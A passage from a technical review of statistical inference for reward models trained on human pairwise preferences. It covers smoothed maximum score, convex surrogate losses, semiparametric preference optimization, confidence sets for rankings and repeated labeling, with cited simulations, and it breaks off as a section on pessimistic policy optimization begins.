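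In *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, Takatsu (2025) studies a related method that compares likelihoods on held-out data. He shows that its coverage can approach 100% at any nominal level, even though the sets shrink at the best possible rate. He corrects this by studentizing the comparison and subtracting an estimate of the first fit's excess loss. In Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's simulations of a high-dimensional mean, this correction reduced the radius of the set from more than twice to about 1.5 times that of a Wald set. For the 0-1 loss, though, estimating the excess loss would require the curvature H, which this approach was meant to avoid. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla concede that such an estimate may be difficult or impossible in irregular problems.

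They suggest two other remedies. One swaps the roles of the halves and combines the resulting sets by majority vote. The other compares each candidate θ with a mixture of θ and θ̂₁ rather than with θ̂₁ itself, which reduces Δ. They leave the theory of the mixture to future work.

They also acknowledge that the sets can be non-convex or disconnected, though in smooth problems the sets are close to the usual ellipsoids. For convex losses, one can make the set convex by estimating the variance at a fixed point from a third split of the data. This doesn't help with the 0-1 loss, because its average has many separate local minima.

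They say that one seldom needs to list the set. To estimate its diameter, they start at θ̂₁, move along a great circle in a random direction, and use repeated halving to find the largest angle at which the candidate is still in the set. They then try directions at right angles to the first and report twice the largest angle found. With 2,880 features and ten steps per direction, this takes about 29,000 passes over the held-out data and no refitting. The search has no formal guarantee, and it can miss a separate piece of the set or a narrow direction in which the set extends far.

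### Testing a rival reward model

To check whether a rival reward model belongs to the set, the developer scores the held-out pairs once with the rival and once with the first fit, finds the pairs they rank differently, and applies the rule for w and m. Neither model has to be linear. The rival could be a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or a model from another company that provides only scores. If the candidates include networks, θ₀ is the network with the lowest expected 0-1 loss.

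With 100,000 held-out comparisons and 8,000 disagreements, the test rejects a rival about 80% of the time if the rival's expected accuracy is 0.22 percentage points below the first fit's. If the two have the same expected accuracy, the rival stays in the set 95% of the time, however differently it ranks responses.

A developer can test any number of rivals without adjusting the confidence level, and can even choose them after looking at the held-out data. If there is a single best reward model, the only possible mistake is to reject it, which happens at most about 5% of the time however many others are tested. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a rival may pass because it is close to the best model or only because the first fit was poor.

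## Replacing the jump with a smooth loss

The methods so far keep the 0-1 loss and work around its jump. A developer could instead train with a smooth loss and then use a Wald interval or the ordinary bootstrap. The Bradley–Terry loss is smooth, but its intervals can narrow around the wrong direction when annotators have different preferences. A useful substitute has to be smooth enough for ordinary inference and still lead to the direction of the average weights θ̄.

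### Narrowing the curve as data accumulate

The economist Joel Horowitz proposed such a substitute in 1992, the smoothed maximum score estimator. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 otherwise. Maximum score looks for the θ with the highest average of y times a step function, which is 1 when z · θ is positive and 0 otherwise. Horowitz replaced the step with a smooth curve and maximized

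average of y · K(z · θ / h)

where K rises from 0 to 1 and the bandwidth h sets the width of the rise. The first weight stays fixed at 1, since otherwise a longer weight vector would make the curve steeper. The bandwidth shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows.

Only comparisons within about h of a tie lie on the sloping part of the curve. There are about nh of them, each with a slope of order 1/h, so the noise in θ̂ is of order 1/√(nh). If nh³ grows without limit, this noise is much smaller than h, and moving θ by that much hardly changes which comparisons lie on the slope. The noise in the loss is then almost linear in θ, which makes θ̂ asymptotically normal. The kernel estimate of the curvature H in the reshaped bootstrap requires the same condition on h.

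Smoothing also moves the maximum away from the true weights. If the choice probabilities have s derivatives and K has a suitable shape, this bias is of order h^s. Setting it equal to the noise gives a bandwidth of order n^(−1/(2s + 1)) and an error of order

n^(−s/(2s + 1))

which is the rate that Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, attributes to Horowitz. For s = 1 it is the cube-root rate. For s = 2 it is n^(−2/5), or 0.0076 at n = 200,000, compared with 0.017 for the cube-root rate and 0.0022 for the root-n rate. Going beyond s = 2 requires a curve K that overshoots 0 and 1 before settling. The exponent does not depend on the number of features, because the smoothing acts only on the score difference z · θ. Seijo and Sen's smooth bootstrap, by contrast, needs more derivatives than there are features.

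At the bandwidth that minimizes mean squared error for s = 2, the smoothing bias is half a standard error, which lowers the coverage of a nominal 95% Wald interval to about 92%. The ordinary bootstrap does not correct this, because its refits vary around the maximum of the smoothed objective and so reproduce the noise but not the bias. A developer has to either estimate the bias and subtract it, or choose a smaller bandwidth and accept a longer interval.

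*Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Horowitz's result that no estimator can have a better worst-case rate under the assumptions of maximum score alone. Reaching the root-n rate requires further assumptions about the population.

### Bias from the annealed sigmoid

The sign estimator's experiment also used a smoothed objective. Aouad and colleagues replaced the sign of a score difference t with 2σ(λt) − 1. They started at λ = 1 and repeatedly multiplied λ by 1.02 until it reached 15, a technique called annealing. The curve is shallow at first, so nearly every comparison affects the direction of training, and it comes closer to the 0-1 loss as it steepens. Because λ stops at 15, the result is still a smoothed estimate with a bandwidth of about 1/15, and its bias depends on that final value.

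The earlier example with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) shows how much this can matter. The average is (1, 0), and the features are standard normal. If the fitted weight vector has length 1, one can calculate the direction it converges to for each final λ:

| Final λ | Angle from the average weights |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 13° |
| 1 | 10.5° |
| 5 | 2.4° |
| 15 | 0.35° |

When λ is close to 0, the curve is almost a straight line over the range of the data. The fit then points along the average of y times z, which for normally distributed features is exactly the direction of the Bradley–Terry fit. Annealing therefore moves the target from the Bradley–Terry direction towards the average weights, and by λ = 15 little of the bias remains.

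That conclusion depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, and about 16% of comparisons fall where σ(λt) is between 5% and 95%. If the standard deviation were 0.1, about 95% of comparisons would fall there, and two thirds of the Bradley–Terry bias would remain. A final λ of 15 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. Aouad and colleagues report that values in the low tens are enough because the sigmoid saturates quickly, but this holds only if most score differences are large compared with 1/λ. If the length of θ isn't fixed during training, the weights can also grow and make the curve steeper.

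The normal approximation is accurate only if estimation error changes scores by much less than the width of the curve, so a smooth objective does not guarantee accuracy either. The sign estimator disagreed with the true ranking on 8.2% of pairs. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, that corresponds to a typical change in score of 0.26, about four times the curve's width of 1/15. A Wald interval computed at the end of a run with this much error would have no theoretical support.

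### A fixed smooth loss

Liu and colleagues remove the bandwidth and use the same smooth loss for every sample size. They ask when its minimizer points in the same direction as the maximum score solution. The loss must be strictly convex and decreasing in the margin m. The Bradley–Terry loss, the probit loss −log Φ(am) and the pseudo-Huber loss √(a² + m²) − m all qualify, where a is a positive constant. The hinge loss does not qualify because it is not strictly convex.

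Let t = z · θ₀ be the true score difference. Two conditions do most of the work:

1. The probability of choosing the first response depends on the features only through t. It is above one half when t is positive and below one half when t is negative.
2. For any weights b, the average of z · b among pairs with the same t is a multiple of t.

The first is called a single-index condition. It does not require the curve that relates t to the choice probability to be logistic or known. The second concerns only the features and holds if their distribution is centred at zero and has elliptical contours, as the normal, Student's t and Laplace distributions do.

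To see why these conditions are enough, take any candidate b and split its score into two parts:

z · b = a t + W

where a is the multiple from the second condition and W averages zero among pairs with the same t. By the first condition, W has no bearing on which response the annotator chooses once t is known. It only adds noise to the predicted score, and adding noise to the argument of a convex function raises its average. The candidate aθ₀, which has the same first part and no W, therefore has an expected loss at least as low. The best candidate must be a multiple of θ₀, and the rest of the proof shows that the multiple is positive.

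Standard theory then applies. The error shrinks at the root-n rate and has a normal limit. Wald intervals and the ordinary bootstrap are both valid, although the bootstrap fails for the 0-1 loss.

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues estimated the direction of two weights from correlated features, with logistic noise in the choices and a true direction of (1, 1)/√2. They drew 10,000 samples for each setting. For normal features, the root mean squared errors, in radians, and the coverage of 95% intervals were:

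| Loss | Error, n = 250 | Error, n = 1,000 | Wald coverage | Bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.373 | 0.242 | – | – |
| Logistic | 0.202 | 0.101 | 92.1%, then 94.5% | 93.7%, then 95.2% |
| Pseudo-Huber | 0.184 | 0.091 | 93.1%, then 94.5% | 94.1%, then 94.9% |
| Probit | 0.165 | 0.082 | 93.8%, then 94.9% | 94.3%, then 95.0% |

Quadrupling the data halved the error for every smooth loss but cut the error for the 0-1 loss by only 35%, close to the 37% that a cube-root rate implies. Results were similar for Student's t and Laplace features. The bootstrap helped mainly at n = 250, where the Wald intervals were slightly too short.

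These simulations satisfy both conditions by construction, so they confirm the theory but don't test what happens when a condition fails. The ranking of the losses is also misleading. Since the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss is maximum likelihood, and its error of 0.101 is about the smallest that standard theory allows. The other two losses probably have lower errors because the simulation fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. If the best length for a loss is greater than 1, this restriction pulls the fit towards the direction in which the features vary most, which here is the true direction. In other populations the same restriction would cause bias. A developer who uses a convex loss should leave the length free during training and divide the weight vector by it afterwards.

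### Why the old bias returns

Aouad and colleagues appear to say the opposite. They warn that a convex surrogate for the 0-1 loss would "essentially revert to the RLHF estimator", meaning the Bradley–Terry fit. The usual justification for convex surrogates assumes the model can represent the choice probabilities, and they point out that a single reward cannot do so when annotators differ.

Both papers are right about the populations they study. The two-type example, which Aouad and colleagues use as their counterexample, shows where they part. Its features are normal, so the second condition holds, and so does symmetric heterogeneity. The true score difference is t = z₁, the first feature difference, but the share of choices that go to the first response is

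½ [σ(2z₁ − z₂) + σ(z₂)]

which also depends on z₂. Among pairs with z₁ = 1, the shares are:

| z₂ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the first response | 61% | 69% | 73% | 61% |

The single-index condition therefore fails. The 0-1 loss requires only that the majority be on the correct side in every column, which is still true here. A logistic fit also depends on the size of the majority. For a given z₁, the share on average rises with z₂, so the fit gives the second feature a positive weight and is 13 degrees off the true direction. In the proof above, W is now informative about the choice, and removing it from the score no longer lowers the expected loss.

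Ordinary inference would make this error look well established. By a rough calculation, a typical 95% interval for the second weight excludes zero, the correct value, after fewer than a thousand comparisons.

The single-index condition allows some disagreement among annotators. The choice probability still depends only on t if all annotators rank responses by the same reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it, much as in the model of Liu, Lu and Sun.

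The condition is also stronger than necessary. If the features are standard normal and annotators' weights spread equally in all directions around the average, the choice probability depends both on t and on how far a pair's features extend in the other directions. But the probability changes by the same amount on either side, so the logistic fit still has the right direction. A developer can look for problems by grouping pairs with similar fitted scores and checking whether the majority's size varies with other features. This is easy with two features, but with 2,880 the majority's size could vary in too many ways to check.

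Horowitz's shrinking bandwidth avoids the problem because it discards comparisons away from a tie as the sample grows. In the two-type example, the average effect of z₂ on the share is zero at z₁ = 0 and positive on either side. Comparisons further from a tie make the root-n rate possible, but they also cause the bias.

### Learning the link together with the policy

The link function is the curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic link. Kallus treats the link as unknown and trains the policy without a separate reward model.

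For the best policy under a divergence penalty, the difference in log(π/π₀) between any two responses to the same prompt equals their reward difference divided by τ. A policy therefore implies a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, fits this implied reward to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the policy being trained can represent the best policy, the true choice probabilities depend only on the difference in log(π/π₀), which gives a single-index model with an unknown link. Unlike Liu and colleagues' result, this one doesn't require linear rewards or elliptical features, because the training procedure handles the link explicitly.

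Kallus proposes three methods, one of which is profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO). For each candidate policy, PSPO fits the best increasing curve to the choices, and it then selects the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy but does not establish how fast.

The orthogonalized version (OSPO) estimates the link by averaging the choices made in comparisons with similar implied reward differences. Small errors in the estimated link affect the policy only through their squares and products, so a moderately accurate link is enough. Because the estimated link may increase or decrease, OSPO can reverse the policy's preferences, so a final step uses the labels to correct the sign.

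The ranking version (RSPO) takes one pair in which the annotator chose the first response and another in which the annotator chose the second, and checks whether the implied reward difference (first response minus second) is larger in the pair where the first was chosen. Maximum score compares each reward difference with zero, whereas RSPO compares it with the differences in all the other pairs, and averaging over so many thresholds smooths out the jump. For linear rewards, earlier work had already shown that this type of estimator converges at a root-n rate and is asymptotically normal.

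For policy classes of limited complexity, the guaranteed error of OSPO and RSPO shrinks at the root-n rate up to a logarithmic factor. For flexible classes it shrinks more slowly. In one of Kallus's examples, the rates are n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. At n = 200,000 these are about 0.05 and 0.36 before constants, so the RSPO guarantee is very weak. After training, the developer uses a separate sample of prompts to set how strongly the policy departs from the reference model. This step adds an error that shrinks at about the root-n rate in the number of prompts.

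Leaving the link unknown protects against assuming the wrong curve, but not against annotators who want different things. Kallus describes the zero-median assumption behind maximum score as strictly more general than a shared link. In the two-type example, no single link fits because pairs with the same z₁ have different shares. All three methods use comparisons away from a tie, where the share rises on average with z₂, so they would give the second feature some weight, as the logistic fit does.

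Kallus's experiments vary only the link. In the first, a small neural network chose among ten actions after training on 1,000 simulated comparisons, with 1,000 repetitions. The link was

½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s))

where u is the reward difference. It is logistic for s = 0. As s grows it becomes flat around zero, and at s = 1.5 its slope at a tie is only about 1% of the slope at s = 0. All methods did well with the logistic link. As s increased, DPO deteriorated, while OSPO remained the best method throughout. PSPO was less accurate but stayed roughly level. RSPO deteriorated as well, because the experiment replaced its ranking objective with a logistic loss over pairs of comparisons to make it trainable, and the theorem for RSPO does not cover that substitute.

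These links would also be hard for the sign estimator, although they satisfy its assumptions about majorities. At s = 1.5, a reward difference of 0.5 produces a majority of only 51%, so comparisons near a tie contain almost no information. When annotators share one link, methods that use the rest of the data have a large advantage.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences over two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable alternative, while PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

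None of this provides a confidence set for the learned reward or policy. The error bounds contain unknown constants, and the 90% intervals in the plots describe variation between repeated experiments. For linear rewards and a shared link function, older asymptotic normality results for rank estimators could supply intervals. For a neural policy, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's held-out test can still be used, because log(π/π₀) is also a score.

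### Voting on each training step

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating either a reward or a link. Their method adjusts the d parameters θ of a policy by trial and error:

1. Draw a random direction v and form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small step.
2. Let both policies act, and collect N pairs of batches, with D episodes from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask annotators which batch in each pair is better, and take a majority vote.
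4. Move θ along v if the second policy wins, and along −v if it loses.

The second policy should win when moving in the direction v increases the average true reward, so on average the steps follow the slope of that reward. The link function must be increasing and symmetric for the vote to work, but it doesn't have to be known. The sign estimator uses majorities in the same way, but compares pairs of responses instead of whole policies.

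The majority can still be wrong about which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose the second policy is slightly better in nine episodes out of ten but fails so badly in the tenth that its average is lower. It will still win most comparisons of single episodes. Larger batches reduce this problem because their averages are closer to the policies' true values, but people find it hard to judge the average quality of many episodes. The step μ must also be large enough for annotators to tell the policies apart.

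After T steps with episodes of length H, the slope of the true reward at the returned policy is, on average and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

Here σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at a tie, and ε_D, which is at most of order H/√D, is the smallest difference in value that comparisons of batches can reliably detect. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many comparisons per step, and halving the bound on the third takes batches 16 times as large. A small gradient means the policy is near a stationary point, which may be a local optimum rather than the best policy.

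Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 50 random seeds and one pair of episodes per step. The simulated annotators followed either a logistic or a linear link. The other methods assumed a logistic link throughout, including ZPG, an earlier method of theirs that converts votes into reward differences. The average final returns were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
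|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points when the link changed, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. The link may not fully explain this gap. If each pair of episodes received a single vote, ZPG's estimated reward difference could take only two values, and its steps would differ from those of Sign-SZPO only in length. The gap could then reflect how well each step length suited the task. The reward-model method overoptimized even with the correct link, as its learned reward kept rising while the true return fell below that of the starting policy.

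In the published version of *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying describe these experiments as a proof of concept, not a validation with human annotators. The margins they report around the returns, mostly between 35 and 110 points, reflect variation between random seeds. The method doesn't estimate a reward, so it produces no confidence set for one. A developer could attach a binomial interval to the vote at each step, but with one comparison per step the interval would be too wide to rule anything out.

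## From a confidence set to a statement about rankings

A developer needs to know whether one response is better than another, and rarely needs the reward model's weights themselves. Given a confidence set for the weights, the developer can rank response A above response B if every weight vector in the set gives A the higher score. If the order depends on which weight vector is used, the pair is undecided.

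A 95% set contains the true direction θ₀ in 95% of repeated samples. When it does, θ₀ is one of the directions that must agree before the rule ranks a pair, so every ranking the rule produces matches θ₀. The developer can check any number of pairs, even pairs chosen after seeing the data, because a ranking can be wrong only if the set does not contain θ₀.

The rankings are also consistent with each other. If every function in the set puts A above B and B above C, then every function puts A above C. If k of the N responses to a prompt are certainly above a given response and m are certainly below it, its rank is between k + 1 and N − m.

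Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) use this counting method to rank whole language models in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to votes from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and let each model's score depend on the type of prompt. For prompts tagged only as code, Qwen-Max ranked first of ten models, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 1 to 4. Across all ten models and ten prompt types, only two of the 100 intervals contained a single rank. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same method to draw up shortlists. A model is certainly in the top five if its worst possible rank is fifth or better.

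To apply the rule to one pair, the developer looks for the function in the set that is least favourable to A. This is easy if the set is an ellipsoid, but Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's irregular sets require a search. If the search finds a function that scores B above A, the pair is undecided, but failing to find one doesn't prove that A is better.

### The geometry of a cone

Suppose the set contains every direction within an angle r of the estimated direction. Let z be the feature difference between A and B, and φ the angle between z and the estimated direction. The direction in the cone that is least favourable to A makes an angle of φ + r with z. A therefore wins under every direction in the cone only if φ + r is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin r. The argument for B is the same with the signs reversed, so a pair is decided when

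|cos φ| > sin r

For r = 10 degrees, the threshold is 0.174, and the undecided pairs are those with φ between 80 and 100 degrees. With two features and feature differences spread evenly in all directions, these make up 20/180, or about 11%, of all pairs.

With 2,880 features, also evenly spread, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√2,880 = 0.019, and fewer than one pair in 10²⁰ would exceed the threshold. r would have to be about 0.7 degrees to decide even half the pairs.

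Yet the estimate itself would be no worse than in two dimensions, since an estimated direction exactly 10 degrees from the true one ranks 5.6% of pairs wrongly in both cases. The results differ because the rule uses the worst direction in the cone for each pair separately. With 2,880 features, directions in the cone can tilt away from the estimate in so many ways that, for almost any pair, at least one of them reverses the ranking.

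These figures are only illustrative, because real features are not evenly spread, as the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest. A round cone is also a poor shape for real data. A set that is wide only in directions along which responses barely differ leaves far fewer pairs undecided than a round cone of the same angle. The share of realistic pairs that a set decides therefore measures its usefulness better than its angle does.

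### One pair at a time

A developer who cares about a single pair can do much better. In the reshaped bootstrap, the first weight is fixed at 1 and θ contains the others, so a pair with feature differences x₁ and x₂ has the estimated score difference x₁ + x₂ · θ̂. After each refit, the developer records x₂ · (θ̃* − θ̂). If a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these numbers, the 95% interval for the score difference runs from

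x₁ + x₂ · θ̂ − b to x₁ + x₂ · θ̂ − a

and the pair is decided if the interval excludes zero.

This works because the theorem of Cattaneo and colleagues covers the joint distribution of the errors in all the weights, and therefore the distribution of any combination of those errors. The percentiles are valid only if that combination has a continuous limit distribution, which follows from the result of Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues after a change of coordinates. The same refits can be used for every pair.

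In the one-weight simulation with logistic errors and 1,000 comparisons, a correct interval for θ is about 0.48 long, which leaves about 7% of new pairs undecided. All the pairs' intervals come from that one interval for θ, so they are right or wrong together, and a statement about every pair doesn't need a wider interval. With more weights, a statement about every pair can leave many more pairs undecided than testing them one at a time. Suppose the estimate is 10 degrees off with 2,880 evenly spread features, and the error is equally likely to point in any direction. Testing pairs one at a time would leave about 27% undecided, while the cone leaves almost all of them undecided.

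For an estimator with a normal limit, one can express this cost in standard errors. If the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the lowest score difference in it is

θ̂ · z − q · √(zᵀVz / n)

where q² is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights. For a fixed list of pairs, the Bonferroni correction instead divides the permitted 5% error equally among them.

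| Pairs covered by the 95% statement | Standard errors needed to decide a pair |
|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.96 |
| All 45 pairs among ten responses | 3.3 |
| The 43,834 pairs in the sign estimator's experiment | 4.9 |
| Every possible pair, 10 features | 4.3 |
| Every possible pair, 2,880 features | 54.8 |

Testing all 43,834 pairs without correction could produce up to about 1,100 wrong rankings on average. These errors would cluster in some samples, because every test uses the same fit. Selecting pairs by their estimated scores makes errors more likely, because the highest of many estimated scores tends to be an overestimate.

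With 43,834 pairs, the Bonferroni correction needs percentiles so extreme that a bootstrap would take millions of refits to estimate them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues instead simulate the estimation error by drawing from a normal distribution. For each draw, they divide the error in every pair's score difference by its standard error and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 for all the pairs. For the sign estimator, the reshaped bootstrap's refits could replace the normal draws, and about a thousand would be enough.

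One can also start from a joint set and tighten it for one pair. *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (Kaido, Molinari and Stoye, 2016) does this for parameters restricted by moment inequalities, like those in Rosen and Ura's test. Taking the lowest and highest score difference in the joint set gives a valid interval, but it is usually longer than necessary. The method shortens it by lowering the cutoff for keeping a candidate until the interval for the pair's score difference, rather than the set for all the weights, has 95% coverage. The right cutoff depends on the shape of the set near each candidate, so every pair needs its own calculation.

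### Labelling the same pair again

Every interval so far depends on a reward model, which may be wrong about the pair in question. A developer can check a ranking without any model by asking new, randomly chosen annotators to label that one pair and testing whether the majority for A exceeds one half. If the true share is p, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the majority 80% of the time with about

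n = (0.82 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − ½)²

labels.

| True share for A | 51% | 52.6% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | 15,500 | 2,300 | 620 | 150 | 37 |

With 150 labels, A needs at least 86 votes. A one-sided test is appropriate if a reward model fitted to other data had already predicted that A would win.

Ranking a single close pair by labeling it directly can take far fewer labels than improving the reward model. In the one-weight simulation, the pair with x₁ = −1.03 and x₂ = 1 has a true score difference of −0.03. Shrinking the interval for θ to plus or minus 0.03 would take about 512,000 comparisons, while about 4,200 labels on the pair itself would usually settle its ranking, though they would give no information about any other pair.

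*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a sequential test for comparing two language models without fixing the number of labels in advance. Each model has a running total that starts at 1 and grows with evidence in its favour, and the test stops when either total crosses a threshold. The probability of returning the worse model is at most a chosen α. A language model predicts which prompts to show next, and this bound holds even if its predictions are poor.

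A simple version for one pair starts A's total at 1, multiplies it by 1.2 after a vote for A and by 0.8 after a vote against, and stops if it reaches 20. If A's true share of the votes is one half or less, the total cannot grow on average, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. On average, stopping takes about 150 labels with a 60% majority and about 30 with an 80% majority. Pairs with more evenly split votes need factors nearer to 1.

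Repeated labels show only which option the majority prefers, and unless heterogeneity is symmetric, that option may not have the higher average utility. In the population where 70% of users gain 1 and 30% lose 3, about 2,300 labels would usually confirm the wrong ranking. The check is therefore better at detecting a faulty reward model than at showing that a model is correct.

### Wald intervals for rewards

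Liu, Lu and Sun use a formula instead of resampling. In their model, an annotator with characteristics c prefers A to B with probability

σ(s(c) · [r(A) − r(B)])

where the reward r is linear in the response's features and s is linear in characteristics such as age and education. A large s means that the annotator follows the shared reward reliably, and a negative s means that the annotator tends to choose the worse response. The loss is convex in the reward weights and in the annotator weights separately, but not in both together, so they alternate gradient steps between the two.

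Their main theorem shows that the estimates have the same limiting normal distribution as maximum likelihood estimates if training starts close enough to the truth and runs long enough, and if the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. They then construct ordinary Wald intervals, with V equal to the inverse of the information about θ that remains after estimating the annotator weights. In simulations with three reward weights and two annotator weights, the intervals for four rewards had 92% to 94% coverage at n = 200, about 92% at 400 and about 95% at 600.

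They then applied the method to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, with 2,048 response features and 38 annotator characteristics. The training portion contained about 16 comparisons per weight, while their smallest simulation had 40, so the simulations don't show that the intervals are accurate on this data.

Liu, Lu and Sun used the fitted reward to compare one answer from Zephyr with one from Dolly, both open language models, on each of 805 prompts. For a film review, the scores were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Because it includes zero, they recorded a tie. For a Bloody Mary recipe, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, a win for Zephyr. Zephyr's recipe used tequila instead of vodka, but Dolly's answer went off topic with messages about a custom order.

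With each tie counted as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, so it had only six more wins than losses. This could mean that the models are equally good or that most pairs were undecided. The paper uses the comparison to demonstrate the method and does not claim that either model is better.

The intervals for differences may be longer than necessary because Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different language models. Both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance of the difference is zᵀVz / n, where z is the feature difference between the answers.

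The two intervals above are both about 2.32 long, although the prompts and answers have nothing in common. This suggests that most of the variance comes from a component all responses share. Comparisons provide little information about a shared component because, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, they identify only the directions in weight space that affect reward differences. If the two scores have equal variances and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval for their difference is less than a third as long as one that assumes independent errors.

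Dependence in the data has the opposite effect. PRISM's annotators scored several responses to each prompt, and Liu, Lu and Sun turned those scores into pairs. If A outscored B and B outscored C, the label for A against C adds no new information. The 1,500 annotators also contributed about 28 pairs each. The formula treats all pairs as independent, which probably makes its standard errors too small. For example, the estimated effect on s of being aged 55 to 64 is 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289, which is very narrow given that only some of the 1,500 annotators were in that age group.

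If the model is wrong, the inverse information is no longer the right variance. The general formula H⁻¹JH⁻¹ corrects this, and a version that groups pairs by annotator could also handle the dependence. But the corrected interval would still be for the best-fitting reward under the model, which is the Bradley–Terry fit when s is the same for everyone. In the population with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), suppose a pair has feature difference (−0.1, 1). The first response has lower average utility, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher, and with enough data the interval for the difference in reward would lie entirely above zero.

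### Pairs that more data cannot decide

If the data can determine θ₀, and θ₀ gives the two responses different scores, enough comparisons will decide the pair. But some pairs would remain undecided however many comparisons of the same kind the developer collected.

Two responses with exactly the same score are one example, and their interval should include zero. Other pairs depend on features that never varied in the training comparisons. If no annotator chose between an answer with a table and one without, the data contain no information about the weight on tables. Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for models. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of models, a model in one group can't be ranked against a model in the other.

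With a fixed list of pairs, the expected 0-1 loss can fail to identify a direction that the choice probabilities do identify. Suppose the list contains only two pairs, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first response wins 70% of the time in the first pair and exactly 50% in the second. The 70% shows that the first weight is positive, and the 50% shows that the second is zero, so the direction must be (1, 0). But the expected 0-1 loss is the same for every direction with a positive first weight, because either prediction for the tied pair is wrong half the time. As *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out, maximum score discards the information in exact ties.

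In most samples, one response in the tied pair will be slightly ahead by chance. Depending on which one it is, the sign estimator accepts either every direction with a positive second weight or every direction with a negative one. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) proves that this randomness persists as the sample grows, so the estimate converges only to a random set. A developer who treated all the best-fitting directions as a confidence set would therefore declare a winner in the tied pair.

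Refitting on a quarter, a half and all of the data can help diagnose such cases. If the interval for a pair keeps getting shorter, more comparisons should help, but if its length levels off, the developer needs different pairs or features.

This diagnosis fails when the choices do not determine average utility, because the interval keeps shrinking until the pair is ranked as the majority prefers. One remedy is to record response times, as Echenique and colleagues propose. Another is to ask the same annotator about the same pair several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this approach.

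Asking each annotator twice is enough to distinguish a population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 3 from one where everyone gains 0.10. About 37% of annotators in the divided population choose the first response both times, compared with 28% in the uniform one.

Two repeats are not always enough. For any fixed number of repeats d, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that produce identical data but have opposite average preferences. If an annotator chooses A with probability p, the probability of any sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the distribution of the data depends only on the first d moments of p. Those moments do not determine the average utility difference, because the utility difference is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial. However, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the smallest gap in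 average utility.

One of their estimators gives an annotator who chose A in W of d trials the score H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0, and averages these scores over annotators. In the divided population, its expected value has the wrong sign with fewer than eight repeats and the right sign otherwise. Another version needs fewer repeats on average because it draws their number at random for each annotator. In one of their synthetic experiments, it needed an average of only 1 to 2.24 repeats, although a few annotators had to answer many more times.

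The theory assumes that an annotator's repeated choices are independent, but someone who sees the same two answers eight times may remember their earlier choice. Existing data also contain few votes per person, even across different comparisons. In Arena's January 2024 dataset, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

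## Optimizing a policy against the least favourable reward

A confidence set may not determine which of two responses is better, but a policy still has to give each of them some probability. Pessimistic policy optimization scores a policy by the lowest average reward that any function in the confidence set gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. A high estimated reward then counts for little if it rests on poorly estimated weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applied this idea from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets to human comparisons.

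### The max–min rule

Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward, annotators who all follow the same Bradley–Terry model, and a policy that gives one response to each prompt. Their analysis has no KL penalty. The method has three steps:

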